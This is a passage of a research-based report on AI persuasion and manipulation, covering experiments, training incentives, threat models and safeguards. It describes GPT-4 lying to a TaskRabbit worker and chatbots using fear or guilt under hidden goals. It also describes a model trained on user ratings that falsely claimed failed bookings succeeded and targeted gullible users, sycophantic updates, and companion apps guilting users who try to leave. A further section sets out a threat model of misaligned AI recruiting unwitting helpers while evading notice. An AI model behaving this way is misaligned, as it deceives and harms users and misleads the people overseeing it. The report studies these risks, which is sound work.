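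The closest evidence comes from experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which advice influenced people about as much when they thought an AI had written it as when they thought a person had. If the same is true of requests for help, an AI might gain less from being taken for human than it seems to.

How much it matters that someone mistakes an AI for a human probably depends on what they get in return. A worker who solves a puzzle for money gets paid whether a human or an AI asked for help. The victim of a romance-baiting scam wants a relationship, so the fraud depends on her believing that she is talking to a real person. Thongbue Wongbandue likewise set out for New York to meet Meta's chatbot "Big sis Billie" because he believed she was real.

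### What unaware helpers supply

An AI system that can write messages still lacks many of the things people use to act in the world, such as a body, an identity document and a bank account. Websites use CAPTCHAs and phone checks because programs have trouble getting past them. A person who helps can remove such a barrier in a few minutes. GPT-4's plan on TaskRabbit was to obtain a solved puzzle and also the login details of an account that a person had opened, which it could have used again.

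The evaluators gave GPT-4 its false name, phone number and card, but a criminal can buy most of these. Workers in the scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that their bosses bought phone numbers and identity documents from data brokers and used them to open social media accounts. The researchers report that such profiles often cost between $70 and $100. An AI system would still need someone to give it the money, though it might persuade them to do so.

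Dividing a task among several people can also hide its purpose from them. In the compounds, 127 of the 145 insiders described one team handing victims over to another. One worker said he had made people trust him and believe they could have a family with him. He knew he was deceiving them, but said he did not know how the money was taken, because another team took over once the relationship was stable.

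Strangers who each did one small job for an AI system would know even less. One person might register a phone number, another might open an account with it, and a third might collect a parcel. Each would be running an ordinary errand for a polite customer who pays on time. If one refused, the system could ask somebody else, and the person who refused might have nothing to report except an odd request. Someone who knew the customer was an AI would at least have a reason to ask who was running it and what the errand was for.

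## Do AI systems manipulate people without being told to?

AI systems sometimes use manipulative techniques that nobody told them to use. When researchers at Google DeepMind gave a model a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, about one reply in eleven still contained a manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear. Training on users' ratings can also make a chatbot manipulative, and many companies earn more when people spend longer using their products. There is much less evidence about whether an AI system would manipulate people for a purpose of its own, because in these studies people chose the goal or the reward.

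### A hidden goal and no orders to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups of about equal size. The first group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that was given a hidden goal and told to pursue it with specific manipulative techniques. The second talked to a version that was given a hidden goal but wasn't told to manipulate people, and was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The third read one-sided information cards.

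In the policy experiments, people considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. They could then agree to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and chose whether to stake a small extra bonus on their plan. In the health experiments, they compared two food supplements and could trade some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but participants believed their choices would cost them real money.

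A language model checked every reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the AI was told to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when the AI was given only a hidden goal. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on groups of people were the most common. In a separate set of simulated conversations, the rate was 22.3% with only a hidden goal but 1.9% when the AI was told to help the person decide. Most of the manipulation therefore seems to come from giving the AI a side to argue for.

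These rates are rough. The checker was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with ordinary readers on only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

The table shows how often people changed their minds or acted. The first three rows include only people who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Outcome | Information cards | Hidden goal only | Orders to manipulate |
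|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides on the better fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides on the better supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave money to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staked a bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a trial of a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

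Telling the model to manipulate more than tripled how often it used manipulative techniques, but added little to its effect on people. The researchers compared the two versions of the model on four outcomes in each of the three subjects, and the version told to manipulate did significantly better in only three of the 12 comparisons, two of them in health. Neither version got significantly more people to donate to a campaign group or pay for a supplement than the cards did.

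Some techniques may backfire. People were less likely to change their minds or act after conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their minds when it attacked a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are correlations, though, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting.

In health, the version with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards at changing people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it follow its instructions closely, and people found it repetitive. The cards in these experiments were also written as customer reviews, which may have made them unusually persuasive.

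The results also differed by country. Participants in India were more likely than those in Britain and the United States to act on policy and health, though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. Most of this research uses British and American panels, so its findings may not hold elsewhere.

Many people did not notice that the model was working towards a goal. In the finance experiments, participants rated how much they agreed that the model's main priority was helping them make the best decision. The rating was 3.8 out of 5, whichever version they had talked to.

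The version with only a hidden goal resembles a chatbot that a company might well build. A bank could tell its chatbot to recommend the three-year account and to be honest, and believe that this ruled out manipulation. These experiments suggest that the chatbot would still occasionally frighten or shame customers into opening the account.

### Persuasion in everyday advice

People often ask chatbots for advice when nobody has told the chatbot to argue for a side. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in such conversations. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts on politics, marketing, mental health and general explanations into questions. A language model played users with 15 styles of reply, such as venting or arguing, in conversations with five chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers simulated 6,000 conversations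 and, for comparison, instructed the chatbots to persuade in some of them.

Without those instructions, the chatbots used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The list of techniques includes ordinary reasoning, so a bank's chatbot that explained why one account pays more than another would count as persuading. An appeal to logic appeared in 69% of replies, and framing, which means presenting information in a way that emphasises part of it, appeared in 34%. The result shows that chatbots nearly always give reasons, encouragement or emphasis, which isn't necessarily manipulation.

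The researchers also examined 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. Only 63% of these contained a persuasive technique, but people relied more than the chatbots did on negative emotions and personal stories, and only people made threats. The chatbots' style was closer to rational persuasion, except on mental health, where 53% of their replies contained encouragement, compared with 20% across all topics. Encouragement can help somebody who is struggling, but Poungpeth and colleagues warn that it may validate harmful beliefs.

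When told to persuade, the chatbots used more logic and framing. They invited users to reflect on the question in 4% of replies, compared with about 21% without the instructions.

The audit used simulated users, so it can't show whether any of these replies would change a real person's mind. Simulated users may also change how a chatbot behaves. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, when Gemini was given only a hidden goal, it used manipulative techniques more than twice as often with simulated people as with real ones.

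### How training could produce manipulation

A developer can end up with a manipulative chatbot without wanting one. This could happen in five steps.

1. The developer has a model write many replies, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.
2. Part of the score comes from users, who give replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
3. Some users reward replies that please them even when those replies are wrong or harmful.
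4. A thumbs up for flattery counts as much as one for good advice, so training encourages both.
5. If something in the conversation reveals which users reward flattery, the model can score highest by flattering them and being honest with everyone else.

Suppose 98 of every 100 bank customers reward honest advice and two reward flattery.

| How the chatbot behaves | Thumbs up per 100 customers |
|---|---|
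| Flatters everyone | 2 |
| Is honest with everyone | 98 |
| Flatters the two and is honest with the rest | 100 |

Flattering the two people who respond to it raises the score only slightly, but training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score. The bank would see its average rating rise and might never read the two conversations that had gone wrong.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this mechanism on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta that already had ordinary safety training. Language models played the users and rated Llama's replies. The researchers trained Llama on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations and trained it again. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

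In one scenario, users asked the model to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather.

In another scenario, users told the model about temptations such as drugs or theft. The researchers set up only 2% of these users to reward the model for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. The users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible, but the model still learned to tell the two groups apart when the researchers removed that hint.

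The researchers tried two ways to prevent this. Adding examples of safe behaviour had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario it stopped the false claims of success, but the model tried more often to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models. When the researchers asked one of them to reason before replying, its reasoning usually justified harmful advice as good for the user.

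The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does in practice. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble. All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward bad behaviour. The researchers found similar problems in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

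### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar problem appeared in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, by the company's own account, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

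OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem partly because they also depended on users' approval. Automated tests looked good, and most signs from a small trial suggested users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

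This was OpenAI's own early diagnosis. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's account doesn't describe the model singling out vulnerable users. The episode supports the idea that user ratings can make a chatbot sycophantic, but not that a chatbot learns which users to target.

Later evidence is mixed. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, users tended to approve of conversations that could mislead them, but a model like those Anthropic uses to score replies in training did not favour such conversations much. Users' ratings may therefore reward manipulation even if a developer's whole training process does not.

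### When users say goodbye

Companion apps have a more direct reason to hold people's attention, because most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extra features. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these apps do when somebody tries to end a conversation. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said something like "I think I'll log off now", and collected 200 replies from each of six apps.

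| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average across the first five apps was 37.4%. Most often, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the chatbot would be hurt if the user left, hinted at something the user would miss, demanded an answer, or role-played physically holding the user back. These replies came after only four exchanges.

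Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its legal form, and it sold no premium features at the time. That fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, but one app that differs from the others in several ways can't prove it.

The researchers also didn't see the instructions or training data behind any of the apps. A company may have designed the clingy goodbyes, or they may have resulted from training on how long people stayed. Some characters may have been written to be possessive. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and one of those apps, Character.ai, offers millions of characters created by its users.

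The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave a randomly assigned reply, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
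| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Enjoyment did not seem to be the reason people stayed. In a statistical analysis, the extra messages were linked to curiosity after the hint of "one more thing", and to anger after each of the five manipulative replies. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the continued conversations and found that 75% of people had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, including some whom the chatbot had just pretended to grab.

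An extra minute and a half is a small harm, and the experiment didn't test whether people came back more often. In another experiment, these tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. A company that judged its chatbot by the length of each conversation would see the benefit straight away, but might not connect the tactics with the customers it lost later.

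### Would a misaligned system recruit people?

One worry about misaligned AI systems is that they would persuade people to do things they can't do themselves. The argument depends on five claims:

1. An AI system could come to pursue a goal that neither its developer nor its users intended.
2. It would need people's help to achieve that goal.
3. It would seek out that help and, if necessary, manipulate people to get it.
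4. Enough people would agree.
5. Nobody would notice in time to stop it.

Work by Williams and colleagues gives some support to the idea of an unintended goal. Training made their model seek good ratings in unwanted ways, including lying. However, it sought approval only within one or two exchanges, and a system that recruited people would need a goal that lasted across many conversations. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour, though the researchers expect better training methods to change that.

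AI systems need people for some tasks, such as collecting a parcel. But it may be easier for a system that is good with computers to break into an account or buy a service than to talk a stranger into helping. People are slow and can report what they were asked to do, so a system that can do more for itself has less reason to involve them.

The claim that a system would look for helpers has the least direct evidence. GPT-4 lied to the TaskRabbit worker and Gemini used manipulative techniques without being told to, but researchers had given both models their goal. Models don't always try to persuade people even when told to. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 mostly ignored instructions to promote conspiracy theories. Researchers could test the claim better by giving a model a task it can't finish alone, offering it several ways to get help, and recording how often it approaches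 people and what it tells them.

The evidence that people would agree is much stronger, but it covers only small, harmless favours such as signing a petition or trying an app. With riskier requests, an AI system could make up for a low success rate by approaching far more people than a human recruiter can. If one person in a thousand said yes, a system that messaged 10,000 people would still recruit ten helpers.

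Those same messages would also reach 9,990 people who refused, any of whom could report them, so it is harder to believe that nobody would notice. The company running the model may also keep records of its conversations, but records only help if someone acts on them, which Google allegedly failed to do in the case of Jonathan Gavalas. A system could also hide the purpose of a job by splitting it into small errands.

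If a criminal used an AI system to recruit helpers, the first and third claims would be unnecessary, because the criminal would supply the goal and decide to approach people. It would then matter only whether the system needed people, whether enough of them agreed, and whether anyone noticed.

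## Does the influence last, and does it work outside experiments?

Most of an AI system's influence on people's opinions fades within months, although a little can remain. In the longest follow-up so far, the average effect of a conversation about British policy fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median of ten months. It is less clear how much AI systems change people's minds outside experiments. Researchers usually pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign has to get people's attention first.

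### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people whom AI systems and human experts had tried to persuade in their experiments. About two-thirds of the participants in the three policy experiments (2,782 people) rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The table compares them with the control group.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up (95% interval) |
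|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

At follow-up, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the AI's lead over them had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4). The AI kept 14% of its original effect and the human persuaders kept 5%, but these shares are too uncertain to show that an AI's influence fades less than a human's. If the human persuaders' true effect at follow-up were at the top of its interval, they would have kept about a quarter of their original effect.

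Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, even though its long, rapid messages may have given people less time to question its claims, and opinions formed with little thought tend not to last. They also argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they want to hear.

The team did not preregister the follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI returned at a similar rate to people who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained when the team adjusted for drop-out.

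The donation experiment had no detectable effect after four and a half months. At that point, people who had talked to the AI gave 1.4p more of a new £1 than those who had talked to a canvasser (interval −2.2p to 5.0p).

### After a month

Earlier studies followed up sooner and found that more of the effect remained. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues did the same with Americans who had talked to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai report the result in their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay.

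| Conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chatbots on the US presidential election | 1 month | about a third |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on US immigration policy | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Newer models on British policy | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

These shares are only roughly comparable, partly because they depend on the measure. The 57% comes from averaging answers to three questions, each on a five-point scale. When Chen and colleagues instead counted how many people supported the policy on college fees, the effect fell over time from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so less than 40% remained. A short video of a teacher arguing for the same policy had almost the same effect as the chatbot, both immediately and five weeks later.

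A larger share of a smaller initial shift can leave a smaller effect. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump after talking to a chatbot that argued for him, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to one that argued for her. A third of that is roughly one point, less than the 1.9 points that remained after ten months in the policy experiments. People had probably also heard far more about Trump and Harris than about the British state pension age, before and after the conversation.

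If the experiments are comparable at all, most of the effect seems to fade early and the rest more slowly. If instead a constant 40% of the effect survived each month, only 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%, would remain after ten months, and an effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point.

Shorter follow-ups also suggest that much of the loss comes early. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes talking to a chatbot about either cats and dogs or Republicans' views on the environment. The conversation about Republicans made people feel warmer towards them, but most of this effect had gone a week later. In an older test, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), voice conversations about party preference had an effect of only 0.8% after a week.

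Some effects last better. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people on intellectual humility, roughly a willingness to accept that one may be wrong. The effect was as large after two weeks as immediately after the conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found changes that lasted about two weeks, but only 47 people completed its follow-up. How long an effect lasts may depend on the subject, since someone who changes her mind about immigration will soon hear opposing arguments again, while few people will argue against intellectual humility.

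### When influence doesn't need to last

Influence only has to last until the person acts. If a chatbot talks the bank's customer into the three-year account and she signs up at once, her enthusiasm can fade within a week, but she will still lose the interest if she withdraws her money early. The people who signed petitions and gave to charity in experiments also acted within minutes of the conversation.

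An election campaign can take advantage of this by talking to voters shortly before they vote. Changing people's diets or long-term political loyalties is harder, because the effect has to last for months or the persuader has to keep returning.

### The price of attention

In his September 2026 article, Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, accepts that chatbots can persuade people in experiments but doubts that this will matter as much as some people fear. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

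Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the total influence of any digital message depends on how many people see it as well as on how far it moves each of them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each person.

Chen and colleagues tried to work out what that attention would cost a campaign. They spent $199.74 on advertisements inviting users of Meta's platforms to talk to a chatbot about politics, without offering any payment. This produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. Including about five cents each to run the model, a conversation cost $3.68. The researchers assumed that it would have the same lasting effect as in their survey experiment, about 5 percentage points:

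cost per persuaded voter = cost per conversation ÷ lasting effect = $3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

They made the same calculation for other ways of reaching people.

| Way of reaching people | Cost per person reached | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
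| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

Simon cites a range of $48 to $75 from the published version of this work. The chatbot's apparent cost advantage over the video depends on an assumption that strongly favours the chatbot. Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1% of the video's effect in a survey would carry over to a real advertisement, but used 100% for the chatbot. The 1% was the lowest answer from 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. With the median answer, the video's lasting effect would be 0.7 percentage points, and a persuaded voter would cost about $7.

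The researchers acknowledge that they may have understated the video's effect and overstated the chatbot's. They also define a "persuaded voter" as someone who has come to support a policy, and that person may still vote for the same party as before.

In the unpaid campaign, the model accounted for only five cents of the $3.68, and the advertisement accounted for the rest. AI has made the conversation extremely cheap, but a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

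It may also reach few people. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would gain about 57,000 votes. Even that estimate may be too high, because people tend to respond better to universities than to other organisations.

### An invented campaign

A simple calculation shows how reach and persuasiveness combine:

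votes gained = people approached × share who engage × immediate effect × share remaining on polling day

Suppose a campaign messages 1,000,000 people and 1% of them, or 10,000, have a proper conversation with its chatbot. If they voted straight away, the campaign would gain 10 votes for every 100 of them, or 1,000 votes. But only 15% of that effect remains on polling day, so the campaign gains 150 votes.

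| Change to the invented campaign | Votes gained |
|---|---|
| No change | 150 |
| The chatbot is twice as persuasive | 300 |
| The conversations take place just before people vote, so the whole effect remains | 1,000 |
| Half of the people approached engage, instead of 1% | 7,500 |

Doubling any one of the four terms doubles the result, so the term that can change the most matters most. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's immediate effect was less than three times that of random laypeople. Engagement can vary by a factor of 100 or more, from under 1% of people who see an advertisement to nearly everyone in a paid survey. A campaign with a good chatbot would therefore usually gain more by finding people willing to talk to it than by improving the chatbot.

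The invented effect of 10 votes per 100 people is also high for a presidential election. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to a pro-Harris chatbot, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after they talked to a pro-Trump one. In Canada, where people may have been less certain, the increases were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. With an effect of 2 votes per 100 people, the invented campaign would gain 30 votes.

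A small number of extra votes can still decide a close contest. An extra 150 would win a local election that the campaign would otherwise have lost by 100. But the other side could use a chatbot too, which would cancel out some of the gains. The conversation might also replace a leaflet or a canvasser's visit that would have won some of the same votes.

### People who are already talking to a chatbot

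Getting people's attention is less of an obstacle for a company whose chatbot they already use. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for July 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users who sent 18 billion messages a week. OpenAI would not have to pay to reach those users in their conversations, as a campaign would. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could pass to the companies that build persuasive models, since they can decide which positions the models argue for.

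Most of those conversations, however, provide little opportunity for political persuasion. Zu examined 4.3 million public conversations with chatbots and found political content in 3.9% of them, even counting questions about how a state benefit works. People mostly wanted information or help with a document, and rarely expressed an opinion. The 3.9% figure may not hold for users in general, because the conversations came from people who had agreed to share them, used a public site for comparing models, or posted links to them.

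A small slant in many such answers could still add up, but the experiments give little evidence about this because they tested models instructed to persuade.

A companion app has another advantage, because it can return to a subject before the effect of the last conversation wears off. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points to a person's support for something, and 40% of the accumulated effect remains by the next one.

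| Conversation | Effect just before it | Effect just after it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 points | 10 points |
| Second | 4 points | 14 points |
| Third | 5.6 points | 15.6 points |
| After many months | about 6.7 points | about 16.7 points |

In this invented case, repetition keeps the effect from disappearing but doesn't make it grow without limit. The real effect could be weaker if people tire of the argument, or stronger if they come to trust the chatbot. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew more attached to a chatbot over four weeks, but the trial did not test whether attachment made them easier to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the open questions.

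### When nobody pays people to listen

There is little direct evidence about people who aren't paid to take part. Chen and colleagues came closer to real campaigning by running an advertisement that offered no payment, but they measured only whether people replied. They did not question the 55 people afterwards, so nobody knows whether any of them changed their minds. In the transcripts, people recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage with the chatbot than those recruited through Meta.

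The election experiments also differed from ordinary life because, according to Nature Asia, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a study, some people would stop replying once they realised this. Others might never realise it, which could make them easier to persuade.

Hackenburg and colleagues say that campaigns already use AI to text voters. One of their sources is a case study that a firm called Convos published about a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. A firm's account of its own campaign is weak evidence that the texts worked unless it includes a comparison with randomly chosen voters who didn't receive them.

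A campaign could run a proper test at little extra cost. It would have an AI message a random half of a list of voters, then pay an independent polling company to survey both halves some weeks later. The analysis would have to include everyone the AI messaged, even those who ignored it. The difference between the two halves would then reflect how many people the messages reached, how much they persuaded them, and how much the effect had faded. That difference would probably be very small, so the campaign would need a long list to detect it.

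## What protects people from it?

The safeguard with the best evidence is telling people what a chatbot is trying to make them believe. In an experiment from July 2026, this roughly halved the chatbot's effect on people's opinions, while telling them only that they were talking to an AI made almost no difference. The EU's disclosure rule for chatbots requires only that people be told they are talking to an AI. Most other safeguards depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the chatbot, or have worked only under conditions that are hard to reproduce outside an experiment.

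### Saying that it is an AI

Lawmakers have proposed labels for AI-written text partly in the hope that readers will think harder about it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels make a message less persuasive. They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

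On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points out of 100. Support rose 0.1 points more among people who saw the AI label than among people who saw no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0), so the label had little effect, if any. About 95% of the people who saw the label believed it. The researchers chose policies on which few people hold firm views, to give the labels a good chance of having an effect.

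Labels don't seem to matter much in live conversations either. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or other doubtful claim they believed. They introduced the model as an AI to some people and as an "expert" to others. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in other doubtful claims by about 5, with no significant difference between the two introductions. This test was less reliable, because 21% of the people told that the model was an "expert" suspected it was an AI.

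Labels may make no difference because people can already tell they are dealing with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which at least 98% of participants said they had talked to an AI chatbot, with or without a label. But this can't explain the result for written messages. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, and telling people so still made no difference. Participants may have judged the argument by its content.

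Other studies disagree. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. Some of the conflict may come from asking people how persuasive a message is instead of measuring whether it changes their minds. That doesn't explain the results of *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), which measured belief. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, its 554 participants lost more of their belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories when they thought the chatbot was a person. If so, knowing that a chatbot is an AI may protect people a little.

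Labels have a larger effect on pictures than on written arguments. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded the event, so labeling an image as AI-generated can remove the reason to believe the claim. Learning that an AI wrote an argument for a savings account, by contrast, doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

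### Saying what it is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the two kinds of disclosure directly. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-terra, which argued for the policy using facts and evidence. Everyone knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation. Only the notice around the chatbot differed between participants.

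| What people saw | Average change in support (points) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| Notice that the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 |
| The same notice, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

After statistical adjustment, the fuller notice reduced the effect by 6.8 points compared with the AI notice alone (interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw it argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. They did not leave the conversation sooner, though everyone had to stay for at least two exchanges. Outside an experiment, some people would presumably close the chat as soon as they read the notice, so the chat could not persuade them.

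The notice quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its orders to conceal its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which of these mattered. If the orders to conceal the goal alarmed people most, a notice from a company that gave no such orders might protect people less. People may also get used to these notices, and a dishonest company could write a false one.

A different kind of disclosure worked less well in the book-choosing experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a promoted book. The researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books but did not show them its instructions. People also had less reason to resist, because little was at stake.

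Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT corrected people's economic misconceptions. Telling people that it was biased against their party reduced the correction's effect by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). Among those who held a misconception strongly, 34% reversed their view without the warning and 22% with it. People given the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. Ideally, a warning would make people resist bad advice and still accept good advice. Neither this experiment nor the one with the campaign chatbot could test whether warnings do this, because each used only one kind of persuader.

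### Warning people during the conversation

A notice at the start can't show people which later messages to distrust. Smith, Eslami and colleagues built an interface that adds warnings during the conversation, described in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026). Their 488 American participants asked a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money. The chatbot had hidden instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief, for example that high-risk investments are generally a good idea.

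After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking the tag showed them the relevant words, the tactic's name, how it might influence them and the hidden aim it served.

People with the warnings moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief, 78% less than the 15.3 points for people without them. The warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions more than their willingness to act on its advice, so some people may have followed advice from a chatbot they distrusted.

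The chatbot had to choose its tactic and hidden aim before it wrote each reply, and the interface took its warnings directly from that plan. A real interface would lack this advantage, because a fraudster would not supply the plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model look for the tactics in the text alone, its answers barely matched those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

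Even with the warnings, people seldom tried to verify anything. The researchers sorted the 1,927 messages that these participants wrote.

| What people did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Carried on without resisting | 40.5% |
| Disputed what the chatbot had claimed | 28.4% |
| Challenged its motives | 4.6% |
| Asked for sources or proof | 1.1% |

People who more often carried on without resisting moved further towards the harmful belief, though they may have resisted less because they already found the advice convincing.

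Safeguards that rely on users to check an AI's answers therefore need to prompt them to do so. In the health experiment by Liao and Sundar, trust in false answers fell among people who clicked a verification button, while a warning icon had no effect. People also need some reason to be suspicious. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot in the book experiment noticed any bias, but when those people named the books they thought it was promoting, 80% of their answers were correct. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was noticing the steering.

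### Changing the chatbot

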